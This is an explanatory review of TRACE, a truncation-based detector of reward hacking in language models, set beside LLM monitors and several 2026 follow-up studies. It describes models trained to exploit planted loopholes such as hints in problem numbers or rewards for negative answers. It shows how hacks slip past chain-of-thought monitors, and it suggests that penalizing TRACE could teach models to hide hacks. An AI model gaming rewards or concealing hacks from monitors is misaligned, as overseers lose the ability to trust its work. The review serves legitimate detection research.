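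The researchers set the threshold at the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. They reason that this early model succeeds mainly on the easiest problems, so if the trained model needs even less of its trace on harder ones, they classify the run as hacking. But an average is a crude threshold, because many of the early model's own runs will lie above it. A high percentile of those scores would let users of the test choose how many false alarms to accept. The researchers also suggest percentiles, but for cases where the early model already exploits hints, which raises its average and can leave real hacks below the threshold.

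### Planted loopholes

To test TRACE, the researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with four planted loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's number | Any negative number earns the reward |
| Coding | The prompt includes the solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing "else" earns the reward |

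A rewarded response counted as a hack if it depended on the loophole. For loopholes in the prompt, the test was whether the model failed when given a wrong hint. For loopholes in the scoring, the response was scored again without the flaw.

Problem 24 asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. In its trace, the model subtracts 36 from 16, gets −20, calls this clearly incorrect, and then "re-evaluates" to reach 24. When the researchers cut the trace before this apparent correction, the model could already answer 24.

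The paper compares TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the problem and the response and judge whether the response is a hack. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for coding. The paper scores each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. For TRACE, the paper reports F1 gains over the monitors of more than 65% on mathematics and more than 30% on coding.

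On responses from a single model trained with loopholes in its prompts, TRACE scored an F1 close to 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. On coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. F1 depends on how common hacks are. If half the responses were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so a score of 0.6 or 0.7 may be less impressive than it seems.

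The monitors did worst when negative numbers earned the reward. In one run, the model reached 22 in its reasoning and then answered −22, so the trace looked like any other attempt. TRACE caught such runs because the forced answers were negative from early on. It was detecting a tendency to give negative answers, which is still a hack but doesn't require the model to know its final answer in advance.

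Stronger monitors may not close the gap. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) replaced the monitor gpt-4.1-mini with the more capable gpt-5.6-luna, and two detection scores rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. A better monitor helps only if the trace contains some sign of the hack. Monitors have an advantage when exploiting the loophole takes some reasoning. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised a hint of 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to do the calculation in its trace, and the larger monitor could often spot it there.

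In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), who include TRACE's first author, retested TRACE against their own detector. The new detector uses the changes to a model's weights that would make a given trace more likely. They focused on the stage of training when hacking was spreading but not yet dominant. On coding, TRACE again scored about 0.6, while the new detector scored about 0.8. On mathematics, TRACE scored at most 0.53 in the early steps, far below its near-perfect score in the original test.

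The researchers then used each detector to select rewarded responses for further training, hoping to exclude the hacks. On coding, the model solved 19.6% of test problems without relying on the loophole before this training, 15.4% after training on TRACE's selection, and 15.9% after training on a random selection. On mathematics, TRACE's selection did better than a random one, at 35.0% against 32.0%. TRACE's signal on coding therefore seems too weak to filter hacks out of a training set.

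Wang, Joshi and colleagues also claim that TRACE can reveal unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem-number hint, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that the scores separated the groups well enough for a model to recognise a described loophole, which is easier than discovering one.

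### Agreement instead of reward

TRACE has to score every forced answer with the reward. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, instead check whether each forced answer matches the run's own final answer, as in the original early-answering test. They cut each trace every 30 tokens, force five answers at each cut and record how much of the trace the model needs before at least four of the five match its final answer.

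A compressed 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 50 GSM8K problems, each with and without a hint that stated the correct answer. The median run needed 73% of its trace to settle on an answer without the hint and 3% with it. In 43 of the 50 pairs, the run without the hint settled later. A randomly chosen run without the hint has about a 0.88 chance of settling later than a randomly chosen run with it, counting ties as half.

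The separation grew to 0.93 on the 40 problems that the model got right both times. This suggests that the measure was detecting hints rather than errors, even though wrong answers tend to settle late. On those problems, matching the final answer is the same as matching the correct one, so a TRACE curve would be the same. The new measure has the advantage that researchers can use it without a scoring program, but it has not yet been shown to work on tasks that lack one.

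The evidence also covers only one model family and problems with whole-number answers, and the researchers didn't train the model to hack. They compared runs with and without a hint, regardless of whether the model relied on it. The hint stayed in the prompt when they forced early answers, so the model could copy it. Shen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat early commitment as a reason to inspect a run, not as proof of hacking.

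### Whether the answer comes from the trace or the prompt

In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, an overlapping team (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the early signal comes from the prompt. They had the same small model write explanations for 1,000 GSM8K problems, with or without a private answer key. With the key in view, 99.8% of the forced answers were correct with no explanation, and 99.7% were correct with the first tenth of the explanation.

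They then removed the key from the prompt and forced answers from the same explanations. After the first tenth of each explanation, 12.6% of the answers were correct, about the same as for explanations written without a key (11.3%). The partial explanations were the same with and without the key in the prompt, so this is good evidence that the early answers came from the prompt, at least for this model.

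Removing the key doesn't show whether the model relied on it, though. Accuracy on the full responses was 78.2% without a key and 61.3% with a wrong key, and 272 of the 387 wrong responses ended with the key's false answer. A key can therefore influence the final answer even when the start of the explanation shows no trace of it.

For loopholes in the prompt, an early TRACE reward likewise shows only that the model can get the answer from the prompt and the partial trace together. This matters less for the hidden problem numbers than for an openly stated hint. The model trained without loopholes saw the same numbers but still needed most of its trace to earn the reward, because only the hacking model had learned to treat the number as the answer.

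The tests on a single model are less clear because Wang, Joshi and colleagues also counted successful runs on prompts without a loophole as honest. TRACE may therefore have scored well partly by detecting whether a hint was present. A researcher who suspects a particular clue can check a flagged run by removing the clue and forcing the early answers again. If the answers stop earning the reward, the clue was supplying them; otherwise, the model either knows the answer or can work it out quickly.

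### Easy problems, memorized answers and leaked reasoning

MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from a research centre where two of TRACE's authors work, infers from early correct answers that a model "likely relied on a shortcut rather than full reasoning". The curve alone doesn't support this inference, because the honest run on an easy problem in the invented example also produces correct answers early.

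Researchers can control for problem difficulty by comparing the trained model with its earlier version on the same question, or by comparing suspicious questions with others that the earlier version solved equally often. Training may also have made the model better at mathematics, so a problem that was once hard now takes little reasoning. The best control for this is a reference model that received the same training without the loophole. In the TRACE experiments, the reference model's score stayed flat during training, and fell with a second training algorithm, so real improvement didn't look like hacking there.

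Another of their tests makes it unlikely that easy problems explain the result. They put hints only in the Olympiad problems, which made up about a quarter of the training data and were probably harder than the rest. If TRACE were mainly detecting easy problems, it should have flagged the honest runs on the other questions, but its F1 score still rose above 0.8. They accept that the method suits only tasks that need written reasoning. They found that models relied less on their traces when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where the models could guess.

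A model that has memorized an answer also earns reward early, even if it isn't exploiting a loophole. Comparing it with its earlier version on the same question will show whether the earlier version had already memorized the answer. If the model memorized it during the later training, researchers need new problems, or a reference model trained on the same problems, to detect this. This matters for the coding tests because 896 of their 2,297 problems came from the training set.

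A model can also earn an early reward through reasoning leakage, by solving the problem after the cut. A strict answer format largely prevents this in mathematics. The tutoring audit allowed only eight tokens for each forced answer, which leaves almost no room to reason. But a coding answer must be a whole program, and models can reason in its comments. Researchers could ban comments and compare the lengths of the forced programs, but they can't stop a model from working out the solution as it writes the code.

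### When both models face the same cut

TRACE tests whether a model can earn its reward without the rest of the trace. It doesn't need to show how the model would behave if it chose to reason less, so the interruption matters less here than in a study of honesty or refusal. Comparing two models can also remove part of the interruption's effect. If *R* is the reward that a model could earn from a partial trace, and *d* is the loss caused by the interruption, then

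measured difference = (*R*_trained − *R*_reference) − (*d*_trained − *d*_reference).

If the cut affects both models equally, the second bracket is zero. But training can change how much a cut affects a model. A model trained to give its result in answer tags may answer better when a researcher inserts one, which would raise its TRACE score without any hacking. A reference model trained without the loophole also learns this format, but the untrained model used to set TRACE's threshold does not. The cut can also hide a hack. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 distillation in *Reasoning Theater* gave poor forced answers even when its activations predicted the final choice, and a hacking model with that weakness might get a low TRACE score.

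Cutting at percentages causes a further problem if traces differ in length. Suppose an honest model always solves a problem after 200 tokens and then checks its work. If its trace ends at 250 tokens, it has the answer after 80% of the trace, and the area is about 0.2. If training makes it keep checking until 1,000 tokens, it has the answer after 20%, and the area is about 0.8, although it needed just as much reasoning to find it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such overthinking can inflate the score. They propose measuring the increase on questions without loopholes and adjusting the threshold, but leave this to future work. Plotting reward against the number of tokens would also expose the problem.

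The TRACE paper predicts that if developers penalized high TRACE scores during training, a model would learn to exploit the loophole only after a full trace. This hasn't been tested. The model's early answers would then fail like those of an honest model, and cutting both models' traces at the same points would no longer tell them apart.
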